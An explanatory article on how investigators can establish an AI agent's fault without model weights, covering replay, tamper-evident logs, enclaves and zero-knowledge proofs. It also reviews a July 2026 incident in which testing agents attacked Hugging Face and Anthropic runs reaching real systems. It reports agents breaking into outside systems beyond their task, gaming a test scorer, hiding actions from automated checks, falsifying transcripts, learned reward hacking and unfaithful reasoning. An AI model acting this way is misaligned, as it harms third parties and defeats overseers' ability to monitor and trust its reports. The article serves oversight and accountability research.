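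The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step with the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. With the best model's corrections, it succeeded in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 points more than with the placebo at the same steps. No two of the 13 models differed by a statistically reliable amount, and there were five failures that no model could repair.

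In one run of 44 steps, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine models each replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes in five with the placebo. That model's diagnosis was confident but off by one step, and nobody could have measured the harm it did by reading the transcript. But a successful repair shows where someone could have prevented the failure, which may not be where it began.

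Replay has to reproduce the original conditions, and restoring the files exactly may not be enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and compared its continuation with the original run. The restored files were identical, with matching cryptographic hashes, yet the continuations differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched.

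The restored copies matched one another every time, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the error. An expert should therefore compare a replay with the original record before relying on it. The experiment doesn't show that such errors would mislead a real investigation, because it used a fixed script in place of a model and the final graded outcome never changed.

Exact replay may be impossible for a model on a developer's servers, where the same input can produce different outputs. An expert can instead run each version many times and compare how often the deletion occurs, as in the bookshop example. For this, the developer has to keep the old model version running and let someone query it, but doesn't have to hand over the weights.

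### When the written reasoning is not the cause

Line 7 seems to explain the deletion, and other evidence suggests that such written reasoning is useful. When Xu and Gao removed it from the 311 runs described above, the accuracy of three leading models fell by 42 to 46 points, from nearly 60% to about 11 to 15%. The drop probably overstates the value of written reasoning in a real incident, because the injected errors were unusually visible in it.

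The larger difficulty is that a model's reasoning may leave out what led to its answer. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave reasoning models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time, though newer models may behave differently.

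Training can make an agent's recorded reasoning less reliable. Ezell and colleagues describe OpenAI research in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on a programming test by skipping the checks. When developers penalise such reasoning heavily, models can learn to leave it out while continuing to misbehave.

Written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence against a model than in its favor. If the agent had written in line 7 that the database contained live orders and that it would delete them anyway, that would be strong evidence against the model. An innocent explanation in line 7 is weaker evidence, because the real cause might be that training rewarded the agent for finishing quickly. Replaying the run with the database renamed customer-orders can test the explanation. If the agent still deletes the database, the confusion described in line 7 was not necessary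 for the deletion.

### Missing and altered entries

An honest company can have an incomplete trace because it deleted old logs, never turned on text recording, or stored only some runs. Someone may also change the trace afterwards, a problem that arose with transcripts in the July 2026 incident. The bookshop's agent had administrator access, so if the deployer had kept its log in the same account, the agent could have deleted the log too.

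A hash-chained log makes later changes detectable. For each new entry, the logging program computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

new hash = H(previous hash, H(entry, random number))

H is the hash function. If someone edits line 8, its hash and every hash after it change. The random number, which the company stores with the entry, stops an outsider from guessing a short entry and checking the guess against the hash.

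The chain is useless if the person who alters the log can also recompute all the hashes. The logging program therefore has to run where the agent cannot reach it and regularly send the latest hash to someone else, such as the bookshop. Suppose it sends one hash at 14:02:30, covering lines 1 to 6, and another at 14:03:00, covering lines 7 to 11 as well. Someone could still rewrite line 8 in the seconds before the second hash is sent, but any later edit, deletion or insertion in those 11 lines would produce hashes that do not match the ones the bookshop holds.

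A hash chain also lets a company withhold an entry without weakening the rest of the evidence. The deployer could give the bookshop every line except the system prompt, and replace the prompt with its inner hash, H(entry, random number). The bookshop could still verify the whole chain. An expert who later read the prompt in confidence would also need its random number to check the text against that hash.

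The chain can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If faulty software recorded a manager's permission that nobody gave, the chain would preserve that false entry. The model version in line 1 could also be wrong, and proving which model ran requires other techniques. The chain also can't reveal an action that the logging program never recorded, for example because the agent found another route to the database.

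A second, independent log can reveal some of these errors. If the database host recorded a deletion at 14:02:44 and the deployer's trace has no line 9, the trace is incomplete. To hide the deletion, both companies would have to falsify their records in the same way. Line 7 is harder to check because the reasoning never left the developer's servers in readable form. However, the deployer could add any encrypted copy it received to its hash chain.

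## What was released and withheld after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outside researchers later read the agents' transcripts, including their raw reasoning, but never received the model that did most of the damage. The incident is therefore a good indication of how much investigators can learn without a model's weights.

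OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to take ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. About 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that no person had requested. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, and copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, though state law may not have required OpenAI to report anything.

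### Three accounts and the records behind them

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could use these to reconstruct the order of the attack and list the credentials involved, but it could not tell which model was responsible, or whether the attacker was using a commercial service or a model anyone can download.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline in late July. It covers roughly 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Willison (2026) called the timeline extremely detailed, and Forlini notes that it includes lines of code. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to publish it because the records came from Hugging Face's own systems.

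The two companies established whose agents had carried out the intrusion by comparing records, without needing to examine any model's internals. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

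OpenAI's 37-page technical report, published on 26 August, covers a much longer period, from the first warning signs in the spring to the shutdown of the last copies of the model in late July. It draws on internal logs, security alerts, transcripts and training records, and ends with a table of events timed to the minute. Outsiders can check little of it. Forlini points out that it contains no code and omits both the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. OpenAI says that outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. OpenAI had hired them to assist its lawyers, which can allow a company to claim legal privilege over the experts' work.

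The third account, which appeared the same day, is the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found during six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board from which they recovered over 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI to publish complete traces, but only these investigators got to read them.

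### What the reasoning added

OpenAI's report says that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. By then, the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had not switched on that check.

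Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and written reasoning can omit the real cause of an action. Still, a log of commands could hardly have distinguished the two motives, since an agent might download the same private dataset for either reason. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to study the scorer.

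### Was the collection of transcripts complete?

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues tested whether the selection was complete by taking random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. When it repeated the test on about 300 such messages, it traced roughly a quarter.

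OpenAI then invited Wijk and colleagues back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they took 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a particular agent. They could not trace the last one. Given the sample size, the share of all messages that came from agents in the collection could plausibly be as low as 95%, but the collection was clearly close to complete.

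This test is useful beyond the July incident. It needs two records from different systems, such as the messages and the transcripts, and it reveals nothing about the model. An investigator who relies on a developer's own selection of traces should insist on a similar test, because even a selection made in good faith missed most of the relevant activity.

The larger collection also showed that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI's report says it observed no tampering that affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors.

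People read only a small part of this material, which is a serious weakness of the investigation. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out. They found ordinary errors, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data and a summary that did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously.

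Using a different company's model might have been difficult. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI let them use its model without the filters.

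### What OpenAI withheld as intellectual property

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. It used that right for several kinds of material:

- **Raw reasoning.** The private version contained over 100 quotations from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, and the investigators paraphrased others.
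- **Quantities.** These include details of the transcripts' length, the size of the experiments, the budgets of individual agents, and how often the agents' working environments restarted.
- **Some methods of analysis.** The report does not explain how the investigators estimated the length of those restarts, for example.
- **The main model's background.** OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased research model.

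The limit on quotations is the hardest of these to justify. Seventy more short passages would be far too few for distillation. One sentence might reveal a valuable method, but a paraphrase could too, and OpenAI could have removed that sentence without limiting the other quotations.

The limit also kept some evidence from readers. The investigators marked passages they were unsure how to interpret, and they left one out because it was not among the thirty and they did not trust themselves to paraphrase it. Readers could have judged these passages for themselves if they had seen the original wording.

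Agents' budgets are easier to defend as trade secrets because they show how much computing power OpenAI gives a model for a hard task. The exact numbers would do little to help establish fault. OpenAI has already reported that some budgets were far beyond what its customers can buy, and that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report marks a redaction, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is valuable because they had seen what was removed. They also say that the marked redactions about restarts were not material to understanding the incident, but they give no such assurance about those concerning the main model's training. That may be the most important gap for anyone trying to establish fault.

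In its own report, OpenAI disclosed some details of how the models involved were trained. It said they had "increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment" during training, especially when the expected tools did not work. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that such behaviour had increased during training runs that contributed to the incident. It also said it had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents.

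This is much like the sentence in the bookshop developer's change log that is both evidence and a trade secret. OpenAI published the explanation in general terms, with examples, and withheld the training data and the details of its methods. A rival would learn from the explanation that badly designed exercises can teach a model to cheat, which researchers already knew.

OpenAI's admission is credible because it damages the company. Outsiders still cannot check how much of the behaviour came from training, because Wijk and colleagues had no access to the training data. OpenAI also says the incident resulted from a rare and unexpected combination of events, but the only evidence of how rare is OpenAI's own statement.

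### Seven questions, answered without the weights

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Wijk and colleagues answered all of them to some extent, without receiving any weights or running the main model.

| Question | Answer | Did the records settle it without weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran the research model and about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly; OpenAI supplied the fact that the research model was not for release |
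| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with an instruction to use only one specified flaw | Yes, though the public has only a summary |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | A day-by-day account from the first messages to the end of the attack | Yes, with help from the two companies' technical timelines |
| What was their reasoning? | They mostly wanted information about the scorer, and often recognised that the attack was outside their task | Yes, as far as written reasoning is reliable |
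| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks and rarely from people | Mostly; subtle cases could have escaped the search |
| Did they work together? | Yes, about 1,200 did | Yes |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because some of its tasks were impossible | Partly; nobody outside OpenAI tested this by changing the tasks |

Most of these answers came from the agents' actions, messages and instructions. The fourth answer depended on the chain of thought, and the fifth relied on it heavily. No answer in the table required the model's architecture or training methods, which is strong evidence that a useful record can leave out the model's internals.

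OpenAI had asked for the seventh question, which draws attention to the test rather than the model, but the evidence supports the answer. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

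The impossible tasks explain why agents looked for another route, but an agent could also have given up. Separating the causes requires varying them one at a time, which OpenAI did in part. In preliminary experiments, it gave a model the scaffold and system prompt from its commercial coding product, and the rate of attacks on infrastructure fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. If that result holds, OpenAI's decision to test its models without those protections was an important cause. But OpenAI designed and ran the experiments and published only the headline result.

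### What stayed open, and why

| Open question | Why it stayed open |
|---|---|
| How did the behaviour arise in training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | Outside the agreed scope; OpenAI also redacted some of the background |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Outside the scope, and hard to test without running the main model |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Outside the scope |
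| What happened during training in May, and inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July? | Outside the scope |
| How well did OpenAI's safeguards, response and repairs work? | Outside the scope |
| Why did many agents stop at the same moment early on 12 July? | The investigators did not know |
| How large were the agents' budgets? | Secrecy |

Far more questions went unanswered because they were outside the agreed scope than because the information was secret. Several of the excluded subjects are very important for deciding who was at fault. For example, a court would want to know whether OpenAI's managers had enough warning to stop the test, and OpenAI's emails and security alerts would be better evidence of that than the model.

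One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to cooperate with other agents might explain why so many agents followed instructions on the message board. The investigators could not pursue this explanation because it was outside the agreed scope of their investigation. OpenAI's report later gave a similar explanation for the agents' use of improvised channels.

OpenAI kept the investigators away from the main model. It said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. It did not give trade secrecy as its reason. Deactivation was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also ruled out replaying the agents' runs with one thing changed. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could still allow such a test later.

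A day before the agreement, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this included complete transcripts or working copies of the environment, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data. METR also warned that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In August the investigators eventually had nearly complete transcripts and the interviews, but they could run only GPT-5.6 Sol and could not search the training data.

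### Who set the terms?

Critics say this investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates and the first transcripts, the questions needed its agreement, and it could redact the result. It could have ended the arrangement at any time, and it can decline to invite METR or Redwood Research after the next incident. METR took no payment, but the work depended on free credit from OpenAI and permission to use its model at unusually high speed.

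Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on drafts. But they stand by their conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They point out that OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions openly, and supplied more data when they asked.

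The report contains enough findings inconvenient to OpenAI to show that the company did not dictate its conclusions. It discloses that the first transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and its account of the agents' motives differs from OpenAI's. The critics have a stronger case about what the report leaves out, since a reader cannot tell which sentences the authors softened. The NTSB also depends on the maker's engineers, but the maker can't veto what it publishes, whereas OpenAI had the final say over every non-public fact. The exercise is a good precedent for how much a developer can show to outsiders, but OpenAI's control over what the public may read is a poor one.

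### Outside review of redactions

A reader who can't see the redacted material needs to know whether it was important to the conclusions and whether the company had a good reason to remove it. Wijk and colleagues addressed its importance but did not assess whether OpenAI's intellectual property claims were sound.

METR has previously assessed a company's reasons for withholding information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked the redactions accurately. A similar opinion on OpenAI's thirty-quotation limit would have been useful.

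The terms of METR's later reviews have varied. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic had more power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It could have vetoed publication altogether, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but it made no redactions.

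In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic used its rights to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

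| Review | The company's power | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic redacted its own report | They were justified on balance and accurately marked |
| Four developers' internal agents, May 2026 | Each approved the use of its non-public evidence | No unmarked redaction was important |
| OpenAI's July incident, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | No unmarked redaction was important |
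| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto the review | There were none |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | They covered most of the best evidence |

The November terms let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. A company can then keep a secret while readers still learn whether it mattered to the findings. For incident records, a similar right would stop a developer from releasing a trace that looks complete after removing the line that explains the failure.

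The heavy redactions in the November assessment show that giving outside researchers more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. An incident report might need fewer redactions, because the assessment dealt with a subject close to the core of Anthropic's business.

### Anthropic's own incidents

TechFeed reports that Anthropic also disclosed incidents involving its own models. After reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests, the company announced on 30 July that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The prompt described the test environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its task after recognising that it had probably reached a real system.

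By 10 September Anthropic had formally asked METR to investigate these incidents independently and had announced new arrangements for outside evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues, who began their review before that announcement, say they did not have the level of access it describes, and they expect different terms in future. METR's *Updates* lists no report on Anthropic's incidents up to 5 November, but METR publishes some of its research elsewhere.

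An investigator could identify much of the fault in these cases without model internals, because ordinary records could show that the prompt contained a false statement and the network settings were wrong. It is harder to determine why the models carried on, and Anthropic changed its explanation. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company's July explanation relied on what Claude had written in its chain of thought. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis alone. One of the faults it then identified was recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

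Anthropic reached the new diagnosis by rerunning the model from points in the transcripts, asking it questions outside the original setting, and analysing its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The diagnosis is the best evidence so far that even a developer can misjudge its model's part in an incident from a trace. An outside investigator could do the first two tests by sending inputs to the model, but the third requires access to the model's internal workings as it runs. Without any of these tests, METR would have little more evidence than Anthropic had in July.

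## Can investigators test a model without receiving it?

Even with the bookshop's whole trace, including the reasoning, an expert can't be sure that model version 4.2 wrote the delete command, because line 1 only records which model the companies say they used. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money by running something other than the model it advertises, such as sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high or storing the weights at lower precision. A customer who sees only the text can't detect an occasional substitution. If the deployer had quietly switched to a cheaper model, the developer of version 4.2 would have a good defence.

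She also can't tell from the trace whether the agent would have deleted the orders if the database had been named more clearly. To find out, someone has to run the model, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights.

### Replay on the developer's machines

The simplest remedy is for the developer to run the model while the investigator supplies the inputs and watches. This is similar to having experts read Toyota's code in a guarded room, except that the investigator needs to see only the model's inputs and outputs. To replay the run from line 6, the bookshop's expert would bring the trace and the rebuilt databases, and the deployer would supply the scaffold.

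The developer must still have the exact weights and a record of the settings, including the precision of the weights, the version of the software that ran them, and how much randomness the model used in choosing tokens. A developer that replaces version 4.2 a week after the deletion and erases the old file has destroyed the most important piece of evidence. Keeping the file is cheap, since cloud storage costs roughly $20 a month per terabyte. Keeping the model running for customers costs far more, but investigators don't need that. OpenAI kept the weights of the main model in the July incident, although METR could not run it.

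Replaying a run rarely reproduces it exactly, even with random token selection switched off. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that a model's results change with the software routines used and with how many requests the computer processes together. A tiny difference can change one token, which then changes every later one. Engineers can force a fixed order of calculation, which slows the computation somewhat, but a developer that didn't do so before the incident can't recover the original order.

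The expert therefore has to count deletions over many runs. Even if the agent never deletes the wrong database in those runs, it may still do so rarely. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 runs (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and she would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. As a rule of thumb, if a failure never appears in n runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. A popular agent may carry out millions of tasks, so the bookshop could easily be the victim of a failure too rare to show up in a short replay.

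The main weakness of supervised replay is that the investigator has to take the developer's word for which model is running. A developer that corrected the agent's confusion about database names after the incident could run the corrected version, by mistake or on purpose, and the expert would see no deletions.

### A fingerprint of the weights

The developer can make such a substitution easier to catch by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights on the day it releases each version. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, which are far too numerous to guess, but it prevents the developer from later passing off a different file as the original. The developer would need to publish a separate hash for each precision at which it serves the model.

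A hash alone cannot show that the replay runs the right file, because software on the developer's own computer could hash one file and run another. Even if the right file runs in the replay, a different one may have answered the bookshop's request on the day of the deletion. To rule out either problem, investigators need special hardware, a mathematical proof, or a statistical comparison with the logged text.

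### Sealing the model in an enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program on data the machine's owner cannot read, and certifies which program ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests in one when the developer won't share its model and the tester won't share its questions. Adapted to an incident, the procedure would be:

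1. The developer and the investigator agree on a test program and inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with a secret key that nobody can extract. The signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Each side checks the attestation and then encrypts its own material so that only this enclave can open it. The developer sends the model, and the investigator sends the recorded inputs and the changes to test.
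4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave and runs the test.
5. Only the agreed result leaves, such as the number of runs in which the agent deleted the wrong database. A further attestation ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

If the model's hash matches the one the developer published before the incident, the investigator knows the test ran on the right model. She never receives the weights, and the developer can't run one file while showing her the hash of another.

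Schnabl and colleagues also describe a service in which the enclave answers customers' ordinary requests and attests to the model, prompt and response for each one. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed an audit. Investigators could use the same records to confirm line 1 of the bookshop's trace, but only if the deployer had been using the service at the time of the deletion.

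Their prototype was slow, mainly because it ran in Amazon enclaves without graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. They tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
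| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave reduced speed by about 10% and roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The prototype cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it used ordinary processors. At 1.84 tokens per second, an agent run of 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours, and a hundred repetitions would take two months on one machine.

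Newer hardware removes much of this overhead. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave mode. According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the ordinary processor that controls the GPU must also be an enclave, because it handles the readable text and the weights. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the GPU enclave itself. They warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the enclave mode did not support running a model on many GPUs at once, which the largest models require.

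### The pilots

Trask and colleagues ran a pilot with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the dataset. The two organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results.

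People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and agreeing on the test, with everyone on the same call and willing to cooperate. The parties to a lawsuit would argue for much longer over what the program may output, so a judge might have to decide, as judges already do with the terms of protective orders. The pilot also revealed the model's architecture to the researcher, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would with a secret model.

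A larger pilot followed in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves with unreleased prompts. Google DeepMind's *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (2026) emphasises protecting the questions, because a developer that saw them could train its next model on the answers. The pilot is good evidence that a company will let outsiders test a commercial model in an enclave. It is weaker evidence that investigators could replay an incident this way, because the testers asked fixed questions, and replaying an agent also requires its scaffold, tools and a copy of its environment.

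Some tests need more than inputs and outputs. Anthropic's corrected explanation of its own models' incidents, for example, relied partly on their activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would give outside evaluators such signals without the weights, and would limit how much information leaves it. That limit is hard to set because a rival could also learn something about the model from an activation record detailed enough to explain an agent's decision. It is therefore more reasonable for a developer to object to releasing such a record than to releasing a count of deletions.

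Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip's maker, because its secret key signs the attestations. Researchers have broken such hardware with physical attacks, and NVIDIA's guarantee excludes sophisticated ones, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A developer accused of causing harm has a motive to tamper with a machine in its own building, so a neutral company should host it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware so that each side can choose which attestation to believe. That makes the result harder to fake but the model easier to steal, because a thief has to break only one of the machines.

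### Proving an output without showing the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For a given input and output, the developer then generates a file that anyone can use to check that the committed weights produced that output from that input. The file reveals nothing else about the weights, and the method does not depend on a chip maker.

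A checker can verify a calculation without repeating it. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer says that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps, but the checker can pick a random list of n numbers, r, and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r in about 3n² steps. If the calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only their remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/p. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion.

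Real systems apply related tests to the model's entire calculation and use commitments to keep the tables hidden. A hash function generates the random numbers from the developer's commitments, so the developer cannot tailor its errors to those numbers. This produces a file that an expert can check years later without the developer's help.

These methods were impractical for large models until recently. According to Solberg, the 2024 system zkLLM could produce a proof for one use of a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) introduced ZKAudit, which could also prove how a model was trained, but the paper demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than the models inside agents.

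In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove outputs of Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, which makes its outputs easier to prove. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one other system had proved Maverick's outputs before, taking 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it handles many requests at once. Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month.

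| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights | 9 seconds per 1,024-token request in batches of 24, or 59 seconds alone | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

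The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The FlashProve times follow from the speeds reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). Before its first proof, FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to compute the commitment to Maverick's weights, which then covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

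FlashProve's proofs cover less than a court might assume. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof checks only whether one token was the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts truncated replies, so if an agent had ended its message with "Shall I go ahead?", a company could remove the question and still produce a valid proof of the rest.

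Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the point at which the model stopped, but its proofs leak some information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and therefore intends the current version for models whose weights are already public. An investigation might need only a few proofs, and a developer could perhaps accept disclosing those under a protective order if recipients in different cases could not pool them.

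A more basic problem is that both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, because the tests need exact arithmetic. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If Sable's mismatches were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 50-token passages would match throughout. The real rate may be higher, since an agent's text is often more predictable than an encyclopedia's. Even so, a developer that served the ordinary model may later be unable to prove that the model wrote a particular command. To be sure of getting a proof, the developer would have to serve the whole-number version from the start.

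That version does not have to be much worse. For two newer models, Sable's accuracy on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original's. But customers would have to accept this version before anyone knew whether there would be an incident.

### The price of proving a long run

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and a very long agent run might have 100,000. Splitting the run into 98 pieces would allow it to be proved in about 15 minutes on one GPU, at FlashProve's batch rate of 111 tokens per second. But each proof would cover the model's computation on its piece alone, without the tokens that came before. If the agent deleted a database, it may have done so because of a file it read 50,000 tokens earlier, and the proofs would leave out that file's influence.

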